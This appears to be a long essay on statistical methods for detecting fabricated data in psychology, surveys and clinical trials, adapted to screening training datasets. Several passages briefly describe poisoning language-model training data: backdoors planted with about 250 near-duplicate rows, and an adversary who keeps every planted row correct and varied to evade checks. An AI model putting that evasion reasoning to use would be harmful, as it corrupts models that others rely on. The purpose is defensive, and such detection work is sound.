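SPRITE reconstructs data that could have produced a paper's summary statistics. It starts with a set of answers that has the right mean and adjusts them until the standard deviation also matches. The tester then judges whether the result is realistic. In a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of how many carrots children aged 3 to 5 ate, SPRITE suggested that some children must have eaten at least 46. Crone and Green report that other investigators, using GRIM, GRIMMER and further checks, found at least 150 inconsistencies in four of the lab's papers. Journals later retracted 15 of the lab's studies. SPRITE gives only one of the datasets that could fit, so a strange result is a reason to look further but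 doesn't prove that the original data were wrong.

### How well the tests detect fraud

The Cornell case was a success, but investigators were already scrutinizing that lab. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers, mostly from the same journals and years. Crone also used Statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper.

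| Check | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Means that fail GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that fail GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| P-values with a minor error | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| P-values with an error that changes the conclusion | 0.9% | 1.8% |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the retracted papers from the rest, and the retracted papers had fewer wrong p-values. Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care over their reporting to avoid suspicion. The size of the claimed effects distinguished the groups better, with a median of 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the rest.

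The comparison is weaker because few papers gave group sizes, so Crone usually estimated them by dividing the total sample equally. But a wrong sample size usually makes a correct mean fail, so wrong estimates are unlikely to have caused pass rates of 98%.

A more likely reason is that GRIM detects only means that were themselves invented or miscopied. If someone invents the 25 answers and calculates the mean with software, the mean will always pass.

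### Stapel's repeated rows

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented whole datasets and gave many of them to students and colleagues to analyse. According to Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation, 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Ten dissertations Stapel supervised were at least partly fraudulent.

A graduate student helped expose him by looking through the raw data. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* quotes the New York Times account, which describes a dataset with two nearly identical rows, apparently copied and pasted. Crone and Green mention large numbers of duplicated rows. Repeated records, including duplicated patients in clinical trials, have exposed fraud elsewhere too.

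Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) point out in *Don't Get Duped* that forged survey records copied from a genuine interview preserve the expected relationships between answers and can pass many standard tests, including Benford's law. A forger who changes a few answers in each copy also evades a search for exact duplicates.

### The dispute over near-duplicate interviews

Kuriakose and Robbins looked for such altered copies by comparing every pair of respondents within a survey and recording each respondent's highest percentage of identical answers with any other. They treated a match above 85% as suspicious, and a survey as likely to contain falsified data if more than 5% of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five of the more than 1,000 public survey datasets they examined exceeded that 5% threshold.

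The 85% figure came largely from simulations. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions. Respondents' closest matches averaged 66%, and none exceeded 85%. In two long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents had a match above 85%.

The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, disputed the finding. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) argued that the simulations were unrealistic because they apparently made "yes" and "no" equally likely on every question. If a share $p$ of people say yes, two random respondents agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 50% when opinion is evenly divided but 82% when nine in ten say yes. When Simmons and colleagues let $p$ vary at random between questions, average agreement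 rose to two thirds. In a typical simulated survey with 1,000 respondents and 60 questions, 15% of respondents agreed with at least one other respondent on more than 85% of the questions, and this share rose to 91% with 20 questions.

Real surveys gave similar results. Simmons and colleagues examined four American telephone polls whose interviewers worked under live supervision, which made fabrication unlikely. Between 12% and 39% of respondents gave the same answers as another respondent to more than 85% of the questions. The 39% came from a poll with 10,000 respondents, where each person had far more possible matches. The rate was also higher in like-minded groups. On the same 41 questions about religion, 39% of Mormons had such a match, compared with 1% of Jews.

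Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey was not necessarily fraudulent. He accepted that Pew had found one such case, an American survey on religion that was flagged but not fabricated. He also reported that the method had uncovered a small group of fabricated interviews in a survey by the Arab Barometer, the polling project he directs, and had helped another project discover that it had published the wrong data file.

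The American polls are weaker evidence against the 85% threshold than they look, because they had only about 30 to 50 questions and Robbins defended the threshold only for surveys like those he had analysed, which typically had long questionnaires. A long Arab Barometer survey from Lebanon provides stronger evidence. The full survey passed the test, but when Simmons and colleagues drew random sets of its questions, some respondents had a match above 85% even with 100 or 120 questions. Almost none did in an American survey cut to the same length.

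A threshold that suits one country or questionnaire can therefore fail for another, and the one-in-five figure is not an estimate of how many surveys contain fraud. A survey organisation can still use the method to decide which interviews to check first.

### Recomputing answers

A buyer can apply GRIM directly to the many datasets that include quality ratings averaged over several people. If three people gave whole-number ratings, the average must end in .00, .33 or .67, so an average of 3.50 is an error unless one of them skipped the row.

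But GRIM is mainly useful to readers who see only the summary of a study. A buyer of training data has the rows and can often check the answers directly. A program can solve the arithmetic problems again, check whether a quotation appears in its claimed source, or run code against tests. These example-level checks need no reference data and rarely flag correct answers as wrong, provided the checking program is correct.

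Testing code is less conclusive than recomputing arithmetic. Tests show only that the code gives the expected output for the inputs the tester tried, and code with a security weakness can pass every test. The tests can also be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote them, as in the Olmo 3 data.

Metadata can also reveal inconsistencies. Survey organisations look at how long each interview took, and when and where it happened. A buyer can similarly compare a dataset's dates, author identifiers and row counts with the seller's description. If the seller says that 40 people wrote the responses by hand, but one account submitted 900 of them in an hour, the description is wrong. A careful manipulator can invent consistent metadata, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the description is true.

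Wrong answers are usually honest mistakes, as impossible means are in psychology, but a buyer can learn something from where they occur. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong, and a topic that makes up 2% of the rows has 60 of the errors. If errors were equally likely in every row, the topic would have about 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 60 is about 9 standard deviations above the expected number. The topic might just be difficult, but those 60 rows are worth reading.

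Much instruction data can't be checked this way because its prompts have no single correct answer. For example, thousands of different responses could explain to a child why the sky is blue.

### Searching for near-duplicate rows

To find near-duplicates in text, a program can split each row into overlapping runs of, say, three words. The similarity of two rows is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. A million rows form about 500 billion pairs, which are impractical to compare one by one. A standard shortcut, MinHash, puts all possible runs in a random order and records the first one that occurs in each row. The probability that two rows have the same first run equals their similarity, so a program can repeat this with different orders and compare only the rows whose first runs often match.

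Legitimate templates can make prompts look duplicated, just as short questionnaires and like-minded respondents can make survey responses look duplicated. Suppose every prompt in a dataset begins with the same 40 words of instructions, followed by a 10-word product review. Each prompt has 48 three-word runs, of which 38 lie entirely within the instructions. Two prompts with completely different reviews therefore share 38 of their 58 distinct runs, a similarity of 66%. Comparing only the reviews gives a similarity of zero.

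A developer may also deliberately repeat a prompt with several different answers. A larger dataset gives each row more chances of a close match, as in the poll of 10,000 people. The buyer therefore needs a threshold based on honest data with similar templates and a similar number of rows.

Near-duplicate search helps against a manipulator who plants many slightly altered copies of one example. Even if he plants 250 copies, which were enough to create the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a buyer who keeps one row from each group of near-duplicates may be left with only a handful of them. Losing some legitimate repeats usually does little harm. However, a search that compares whole rows can miss planted rows that share only a short trigger, because most of their text differs.

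### When every row is correct and different

A manipulated dataset may have only correct answers and no repeats. For example, a skewed selection of honest financial advice would pass every check in this section. The number sequences that transmitted a preference for an animal could also pass, because they contain no claims to verify and don't have to resemble one another closely.

An adaptive adversary must therefore make every row correct and sufficiently different from the others. He cannot use false labels, or false statements that the buyer can check, so he is limited to effects that a model can learn from accurate rows. He also has to produce and verify more material. That would have been laborious for someone like Stapel, but a language model can now write varied examples quickly, so the extra work is a weak deterrent.

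The rows must still push the model in the same direction, so they have something in common, perhaps the subjects they cover or which of several acceptable answers they give. A buyer can look for such a pattern only by comparing the collection with honest data of the same kind.

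## An experiment in which researchers invented data

To measure how well forensic tests work outside the cases that inspired them, researchers need datasets known to be invented and genuine data on the same subject. Chris Hartgerink, who had worked as a research assistant for Diederik Stapel without suspecting anything, later helped to collect both. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues paid psychologists to invent results for two well-known experiments, then tried to distinguish them from real results. Hartgerink's dissertation, *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (2020), contains the full account.

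The genuine results came from Many Labs, a series of projects in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same experiments and published their raw data. The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen invented dataset gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the genuine data look more suspicious than the invented.

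### Invented summaries

The first experiment was about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard. Thirty-nine psychologists invented results for four estimation questions, such as how high Mount Everest is. For each question they made up the mean and standard deviation of the answers in four groups of 25 people: men and women, each with a low or a high anchor. The results had to show an anchoring effect, but no difference between the sexes and no difference in how strongly the anchor affected them. A spreadsheet showed immediately whether the numbers met these conditions. The participants knew that statisticians would examine their data, though not how, and that the three best forgers would win a bonus. Thirty-six laboratories supplied the genuine results.

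One test, the reversed Fisher method, looks for groups that are too similar. If men and women really don't differ, the p-values for the difference should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a forger who makes the groups nearly identical will produce too many close to 1. The test takes the $k$ p-values above a cut-off $t$, here 0.05, and calculates

$$\chi^2_{2k} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(1-\frac{p_i-t}{1-t}\right),$$

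which is large when the p-values crowd towards 1. Its AUC was 0.50 for the sex differences and 0.52 for the interactions, no better than guessing. The forgers could see these p-values in the spreadsheet as they worked, which may be why they avoided the mistake. The method had worked on Stapel's results when investigators compared means across different papers, a comparison he probably never made himself.

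Variance analysis looks for standard deviations that are too similar across groups. If the true standard deviation is 25, groups of 15 people typically have standard deviations between about 20 and 30. In one misconduct case, three such groups had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65, and simulated honest data were that uniform only 1.2% of the time. The test divides each group's variance by the average variance, measures the spread of the results (by their standard deviation or range), and compares it with the spread in simulated data.

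The test's results depended on which groups it treated as comparable. The version that Hartgerink and colleagues registered in advance assumed that all 16 groups shared one true variance, although some answers were in miles and others in babies born per day. Its AUC was 0.26 using the standard deviation and 0.54 using the range. With the range, it flagged all 39 invented datasets and all 36 genuine ones at the 1% level. When they allowed a different variance for each question and anchor, the AUCs rose to 0.76 and 0.83, and the test caught 9 of the 39 invented datasets with no false alarms. They devised this version after the first one failed, so it needs confirmation on new data.

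Looking for large effects did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for the four questions. The median correlation between anchor and answer was 0.89 in the invented results and 0.66 in the genuine ones. Combining the p-value and variance tests did not improve on the best variance test. The registered combination had an AUC of 0.58, and the best of three later ones had 0.68.

### Invented response times

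The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. They respond more slowly when the word and colour don't match, such as "red" printed in green. Twenty-eight researchers, mostly from Dutch universities, invented a mean and standard deviation of response times for each of 25 people, in both the matching and mismatched conditions. They had no time limit and were interviewed afterwards about their methods. The experiment also included 21 genuine datasets.

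| Test | AUC, matching colours | AUC, mismatched colours |
|---|---|---|
| First digits of means | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| First digits of standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Last digits of means | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Last digits of standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Variance analysis | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of mean with standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Two further tests measured correlations between the two conditions. The correlation between people's means had an AUC of 0.71, and the correlation between their standard deviations had an AUC of 0.55, although a variant of the second test scored above 0.8. The size of the Stroop effect had an AUC of 0.98, again because forgers exaggerated it. A combination of the variance, last-digit and correlation tests reached 0.96.

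The first-digit test was bound to fail, because Benford's law requires data that span a much wider range than response times, which are hardly ever under 50 milliseconds or over 2,000. The test flagged all 49 datasets at the 1% level when applied to the means. The invented means were more spread out than the genuine ones, which probably brought them closer to the law and pushed the AUC towards zero.

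Last digits should be roughly uniform in genuine data, and Hartgerink and colleagues expected forgers to favour some of them. They found no sign of this, but each test used only 25 numbers, half the minimum in the rule of thumb they cite. If a forger used one digit twice as often as each of the others, a test of 25 numbers at the 5% level would detect it only about one time in eight. The laboratory worker studied by Pitt and Hill had recorded over 4,000 colony counts, and their last digits were clearly uneven.

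The correlation tests succeeded with equally few people per dataset. People who respond slowly tend to vary more from one response to the next. A psychologist who knows roughly how long a response takes can invent 25 believable means and then 25 believable standard deviations, but filling in the columns separately will lose this relationship. Even a forger who knows about it has to guess its strength. The correlations in the invented datasets varied much more than those in the genuine ones.

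Variance analysis uses only one column, so a missing relationship between columns can't explain its perfect score. The genuine standard deviations were larger than the invented ones and differed more from person to person. People seem to be better at estimating a typical response time than at estimating how much more erratic one person is than another. Hartgerink and colleagues warn that the perfect separation is probably specific to this sample.

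All of these successes required the genuine datasets. The theoretical model in the variance analysis fitted neither the real data nor the invented data, so every dataset had a p-value of 0.006 or less. An investigator using the usual thresholds would have accused all 21 honest laboratories.

### Random number generators

People are bad at imitating randomness, but forgers can use software to generate it. In the anchoring experiment, 11 of the 39 reported using a generator, and their effects were harder to tell from genuine ones, with an average AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.80 for the others. The gap was small for the best variance test, which had an AUC of 0.78 with a generator and 0.85 without. In the Stroop experiment, 19 of the 28 used a generator, and it made no consistent difference. The variance analysis still detected all of them, and the AUC for effect size was 0.99 with a generator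 and 0.97 without.

The groups were small and chose their own methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. A generator gives each column natural-looking noise, but the forger still has to choose the effect size and how the columns are related.

### The case against automatic screening

Hartgerink and colleagues oppose running such tests automatically over the scientific literature. More than half of the datasets in their experiments were invented, a far higher share than normal. If 2% of papers contained invented data, and a test caught all of them but also flagged 5% of honest papers, only 29% of the flagged papers would contain invented data. (They describe this as about one false detection in three, but about seven in ten detections would be false.) They also point out that invented data may be irregular in one respect and normal in others.

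They would use the better tests to decide what to examine more closely. A researcher who does not know the test results should then do the examination. A buyer of training data can follow the same procedure.

### Classifiers trained on known fabrications

A tester who has examples of invented data can train a classifier to distinguish them from real data. Bradshaw and Payne (2021) tried this in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, using measurements of whether 100 tumours had gained or lost copies of each of 17,156 genes. They invented data for more tumours in three ways: choosing random values within each gene's observed range, drawing each gene's value separately from the real tumours, and using a statistical program to gradually replace every value in a real tumour with an estimate. They trained five kinds of classifier on half of the tumours and tested them on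 the other half. Two thirds of the test tumours were real, so calling every tumour real would be 67% accurate.

| How the tumours were invented | Accuracy from gene values | Accuracy from decimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random values in range | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Real values drawn gene by gene | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Estimates replacing a real tumour | 66–100% | 96–100% |

A relationship between columns is useful evidence of invented data only if the test examines it. Two neighbouring genes had a correlation of 1.0 in the real tumours. The first two methods destroyed this correlation, while the third kept it at 0.97. Yet four of the five classifiers identified every tumour made by the third method from its gene values, and all five did worst on the second. With 75 tumours to learn from and 17,156 genes, the classifiers probably could not learn which genes vary together. A biologist who checked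 whether neighbouring genes had matching values would have easily detected the tumours made by the second method.

Decimal digits worked here because each tumour supplied thousands of numbers and the classifiers compared them with real tumours instead of a theoretical law. Neither was true of the response times. For the third method, the two best classifiers stayed above 95% accuracy with as few as 20 genes, so the difference in digits must have been large. The program's estimates are averages, which may have unusual decimals.

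However, the classifiers were trained on tumours made by the same method as those they had to detect. Bradshaw and Payne wanted to test them on retracted papers, but could not find usable data. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested a classifier on fakes from a source it had not been trained on. They had the language model GPT-4o write 976 fake papers with invented tables of results, and trained the classifier on these and 1,012 real papers. Its AUC was 0.99 on other papers by GPT-4o, but 0.88 on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2.

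The most important clue was how each table's digits related to its headings and row labels. Another language model separately measured how predictable the labels and the digits were. The headings looked much the same in real and fake papers, but the digits in the fakes were more often unusual for a table with such headings. Three doctoral students who judged 50 of the tables by eye had an AUC of only 0.66.

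### Data invented by language models

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets from fictional trials of eye treatments. These datasets failed 103 of 304 forensic checks. Patients' names did not match their gender, first visits took place at weekends, and variables had almost no correlation with one another. The researchers then built a customised version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks, and four of them passed every check. If every check had a false positive rate of 5%, honest data would fail about 15.

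Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes but still get relationships wrong. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, and asked each for 1,000 clinically plausible patients. They did not supply any correlations. Some of the results were:

| Correlation between | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
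|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Some relationships in the invented data are too weak and others are too strong, so a tester can't look only for weak ones. Each model produced only one dataset, so the figures are weak evidence of which model is best.

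Gemini's averages were also too close to the supplied ones. They differed by 0.001 standard deviations on average, whereas a second sample of 1,000 real patients would typically differ by about 0.036. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (2026), Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua found the same kind of excessive agreement when they compared real measurements of an electrical circuit with data from a script written by a language model. The real measurements departed from Ohm's law by a few thousandths of an ohm. The invented ones obeyed it to about 16 decimal places, which suggests that the script calculated one column from the others.

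Another recurring flaw is too little variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews studies in which language models stood in for survey respondents. The models' answers varied less than those of real people.

### Joint patterns in a training dataset

An instruction dataset also has columns a tester can compare, such as topic, response length, prompt difficulty and whether the answer is correct. Somebody who plants rows about one product may match the dataset's overall range of lengths, yet write responses on that topic that are unusually long or unusually uniform in length. Comparing lengths within each topic could reveal this when the overall distribution looks normal.

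It is also useful to check difficulty and error rate together. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy, and in honest data 1% of the easy answers and 9% of the hard ones are wrong. A dataset with 5% wrong answers in both halves has the same overall error rate, but honest mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Someone may have changed answers without regard to difficulty, or a bug may have scrambled some rows.

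The buyer needs several reference datasets because honest datasets differ from one another by much more than chance variation among their rows would explain. Suppose the correlation between difficulty and error averages 0.30 across the reference datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between datasets, and a new dataset of 100,000 rows has a correlation of 0.27. The new correlation is about 10 standard deviations below the average based on chance variation among rows, but only 0.6 standard deviations below it based on variation between honest datasets, which is not unusual. A correlation of 0.12 would be 3.6 standard deviations below the average of the reference datasets and worth investigating.

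An honest new dataset would be more extreme than all of 20 honest reference datasets about 5% of the time, because any of the 21 is equally likely to be the most extreme. Reducing this to 1% takes 99 reference datasets, unless the buyer assumes a particular distribution. Hartgerink and colleagues had data from 36 laboratories for one experiment and 21 for the other, all following the same protocol, and few buyers will have anything comparable.

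### When the reference data are synthetic

The hip-fracture data show how a synthetic reference can mislead a tester. A tester who took Claude's dataset as genuine would expect almost no relationship between rehabilitation and length of stay, and would conclude that the 1,000 real patients were invented. A tester who used GPT's dataset as the reference would suspect both the real data and Gemini's.

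A synthetic dataset still has to be compared with synthetic data from a similar generator, so that the test detects what was added to the usual process. But if the same manipulation affected both datasets, perhaps because they have the same supplier, the comparison won't reveal it. Buyers who generate the reference data themselves avoid a shared supplier, but they may not know which model and filters the seller used.

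### When the forger starts from genuine data

A manipulator can avoid inventing relationships by altering a genuine dataset. Some participants in the Stroop experiment based their invented data on Many Labs data because they thought this would make the fabrication harder to detect. The tests did well overall, but Hartgerink and colleagues did not analyse these participants separately. The altered tumour data are clearer evidence that relationships can survive alteration, since the correlation between neighbouring genes remained almost intact after a program replaced every value.

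Copying real data and altering some of it is also the easiest route for someone manipulating training data, because large public instruction datasets are free to copy. Altering a few hundred rows out of a million will barely change the relationship between topic and length. To pass a joint test, the manipulator must keep the measured relationships close to those in the reference data, which limits how many rows they can alter and how strongly the altered rows can together push the model in one direction.

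Comparing a dataset with its source can reveal copying. In a well-known case in political science, researchers compared the data behind a study by Michael LaCour with an existing dataset and found that they were almost a linear transformation of it. A buyer who finds the public source of an instruction dataset can compare the two row by row and read only what has changed. The comparison also helps detect a skewed selection, because it shows which rows the seller left out. The buyer can't make this comparison if the original is private.

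## Baseline tables and raw patient records in randomised trials

Most forensic tests take their null model from a theoretical law or from other people's data, but in a randomised trial it comes from the trial's own design. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so any differences between the groups before treatment should be due to chance, and statistical theory predicts how large those differences should be. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, based a screening method on this. He later asked researchers for their raw patient records and found far more false data than the method had detected.

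### Groups that are too alike

Most trial reports include a baseline table, which gives each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. If two groups of 100 patients have mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74, with standard deviations of 8.71 and 8.52, the p-value for the difference is about 0.64. As in the reversed Fisher method, too many p-values near 1 mean that the groups are too alike. Carlisle also looks for too many near 0, which mean that the groups are too different.

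Brown (2017), one of the inventors of the GRIM test, explains in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* that a forger wants the groups to look similar and probably doesn't realise that the invented means and standard deviations also determine the p-values.

Carlisle's method combines a trial's $k$ baseline p-values into one score. It converts each to a position on the normal curve and calculates

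$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Phi^{-1}(p_i),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If the variables are independent, $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. Brown gives a set of ten p-values, nine of which are 0.75 or higher. None is remarkable alone, but together they give a $Z$ of 2.9, which has a probability of 0.0018.

The score can miss an improbable cluster of p-values near 0.5. Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025) point out in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* that ten p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would give an unremarkable combined result. Yet the chance that ten independent p-values all fall in that range is one in ten billion.

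### Screening 5,087 trials

Carlisle first analysed trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist who has had many papers retracted. After simulations revealed a fault in the original calculation, Carlisle and four colleagues corrected it in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables* (2015).

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, Carlisle (2017) screened 5,087 trials from eight journals, of which 72 had been retracted. The combined p-value was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in 15.2% of the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% of the retracted ones, compared with an expected 10%. A stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged 8 retracted trials (11%) and 82 unretracted ones (1.6%), when chance alone would produce about one at most among the unretracted trials.

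Those eight are weak evidence that the method finds new fraud, because seven were by Fujii, whose work Carlisle had already analysed. But journals also retract trials for reasons such as missing ethical approval, so some of the 72 may have had genuine baseline data.

Many of the trials may have been flagged for innocent reasons. Brown checked three that ranked high on Carlisle's list for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In a hepatitis trial, one of the three baseline variables was the sum of the other two, and leaving it out raised the p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001. In an epilepsy trial, one group's mean IQ of 92 looked like a typing error. The report of a psoriasis trial apparently labelled standard deviations as standard errors, and correcting this for the two age variables raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.79.

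PREDIMED, a prominent nutrition trial, had a p-value below $10^{-21}$, and the journal investigated and retracted the paper. Among the cases he had detected before his later audit, Carlisle counts it as the only one not caused by deceit.

### The correlation objection

In *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017), the statistician Stephen Senn objects to the null model and gives three reasons why honest trials might not fit it. Baseline variables are often correlated, as height and sex are. Many trials balance the groups within each hospital, which makes them more alike than simple randomisation would. Journals prefer positive results, which a chance imbalance at baseline can help to produce, so published trials are not a random sample of all trials. Carlisle replied that when chance is a poor explanation, "the correct default is to assume that the model is incorrect".

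If every pair of the $k$ converted p-values has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of $Z$ is $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$ instead of 1. With ten variables and a correlation of 0.25, it is 1.8, so a result that seems to have a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 50. Correlation of this size could explain many of Carlisle's 82 flags, but not the 43 unretracted trials with probabilities below $10^{-15}$, because correcting for it would raise those probabilities to at most about 5 in a million. Mislabelled standard errors could produce results that extreme.

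Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, conclude that inconsistency with chance is extremely difficult to prove without information about these correlations. Their statistic measures only whether two groups are too alike. It converts the difference on each variable to a z-score and adds the squares:

$$L^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2.$$

A small total is suspicious. In honest data the average is $k$ whatever the correlations, but the variance ranges from $2k$ for independent variables to $2k^2$ for perfectly correlated ones. Ten close matches are ten coincidences if the variables are independent, but only one if they all measure the same thing. A tester who assumes independence will therefore be too easily surprised. If he aims for a false positive rate of 5%, the actual rates are:

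| Correlation between every pair | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 34% | 50% | 60% |

If the test assumes perfect correlation, it flags almost nothing. Proschan and Shaw suggest instead assuming a correlation of 0.75 between every pair, which is almost certainly too high for a real trial, and treating a low p-value only as a reason to investigate.

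They demonstrate the calculation on a retracted study in which Fujii and colleagues gave 24 dogs one of three doses of a sedative. For two of the groups, $L^2$ over eight baseline variables was 0.26, when it should average 8. The p-value is about 0.00001 if the variables are independent and 0.14 if they are perfectly correlated. It is 0.0055 with a correlation of 0.9 and would be about 0.0004 with the suggested 0.75, so the result is suspicious under any realistic assumption.

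Correlation is less of a problem when investigators pool p-values from many trials. In *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019) examined 319 baseline comparisons from 13 of their own trials and found the p-values roughly evenly spread. Correlation makes the p-values within one trial rise and fall together but does not make high values more common overall, so screening a research group's whole output is safer than judging one trial.

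Rounding distorted their results, because two means that round to the same number give a p-value of 1. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, avoided averages for this reason when they screened 167 spine trials. For two groups of 200 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, they estimate that rounding the mean ages to whole years would make the groups look almost perfectly matched about 70% of the time. The correct figure is about 37%, which is still enough to make many honest trials look suspicious.

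### What the raw records revealed

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. At first Carlisle requested patient records only for trials that looked suspicious. From 2019 the journal requested them routinely from authors in seven countries that submitted many manuscripts. The records came as spreadsheets with one row per patient and one column per variable.

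Carlisle classed data as false if they included copied material, impossible values or incorrect calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led to retraction after publication.

| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The baseline method would have missed most of the trials with false data, since 61 of the 73 had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01. Prior suspicion made little difference to how often Carlisle found false data. Before March 2019, he requested records mostly because of low p-values, and he found false data in 8 of those 16 trials (50%). Under the later policy, he found it in 59 of the 137 trials whose records he received (43%).

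Raw patient records are more informative than a baseline table because a summary discards the order of the values and any repetition. If somebody copies every patient in a group once, the group looks twice as large, but its mean stays the same and its standard deviation hardly changes. The copies are obvious in a sorted spreadsheet. The raw records also contain far more values to examine, with a median of 4,559 cells per spreadsheet compared with ten baseline means in a typical paper.

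Carlisle coloured cells by value, plotted columns in the order the authors supplied them, and examined the digits after the decimal point separately. He also used simulation to estimate how often repeated sequences would occur by chance. One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and its copied blocks became apparent only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial. In another, one group's columns contained repeated sequences, and the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three submissions by the same authors shared some patients, whose ages, heights or weights had been changed. Carlisle noticed this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together. (In trials with several centres, patient records also allow investigators to compare the centres.)

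Summary data were occasionally enough to raise suspicion without the raw patient records. One paper reported 32 patient counts, such as 26 of 100 and 66 of 100, and every count was even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of this is about one in four billion.

### How subjective the judgements were

The 44% is not an estimate of how many trials contain false data. In an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2020), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis notes that the 153 trials were a biased sample, chosen largely because of suspicion or country of origin, and that nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed with Carlisle.

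Carlisle says the paper's most important problem is that "it records my opinion". He was less inclined to trust authors who had previously submitted a zombie trial, and he wonders whether personal bias contributed to the high rates he found for China and Egypt. He also noticed some false data only on a second or third reading.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 of the same submissions in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*. All 35 of the worst trials had patient records available, and features such as sample size and number of authors could not reliably identify them. The study used the original classifications, so it does not independently confirm them.

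Later accounts have overstated the result. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, report that 26% of the trials "contained fabricated data", but Carlisle's zombie category includes trials undermined by incompetence as well as by lying.

The audit probably missed some manipulation too. Ioannidis notes that most of the zombie spreadsheets had blatant problems, such as large copied blocks, and that more skilful manipulators would have escaped detection. Even finding the blatant problems took an experienced reader about three hours per trial.

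Having two people judge separately can make such judgements less subjective. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for its 21 checks on published trials, which do not require patient records.

### Testing what a seller says is random

Senn describes baseline comparisons as tests of the randomisation procedure. A buyer of training data can apply the same reasoning to anything the seller says is random, without reference data.

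One example is a preference dataset, which gives two responses to each prompt and records which one a judge preferred. Sellers often say that the order of the two responses is random. Suppose the preferred response comes first in 5,300 of 10,000 pairs. Random order would give 5,000 on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50,$$

so the observed number is 6 standard errors too high. The probability of a deviation this large in either direction is about 2 in a billion.

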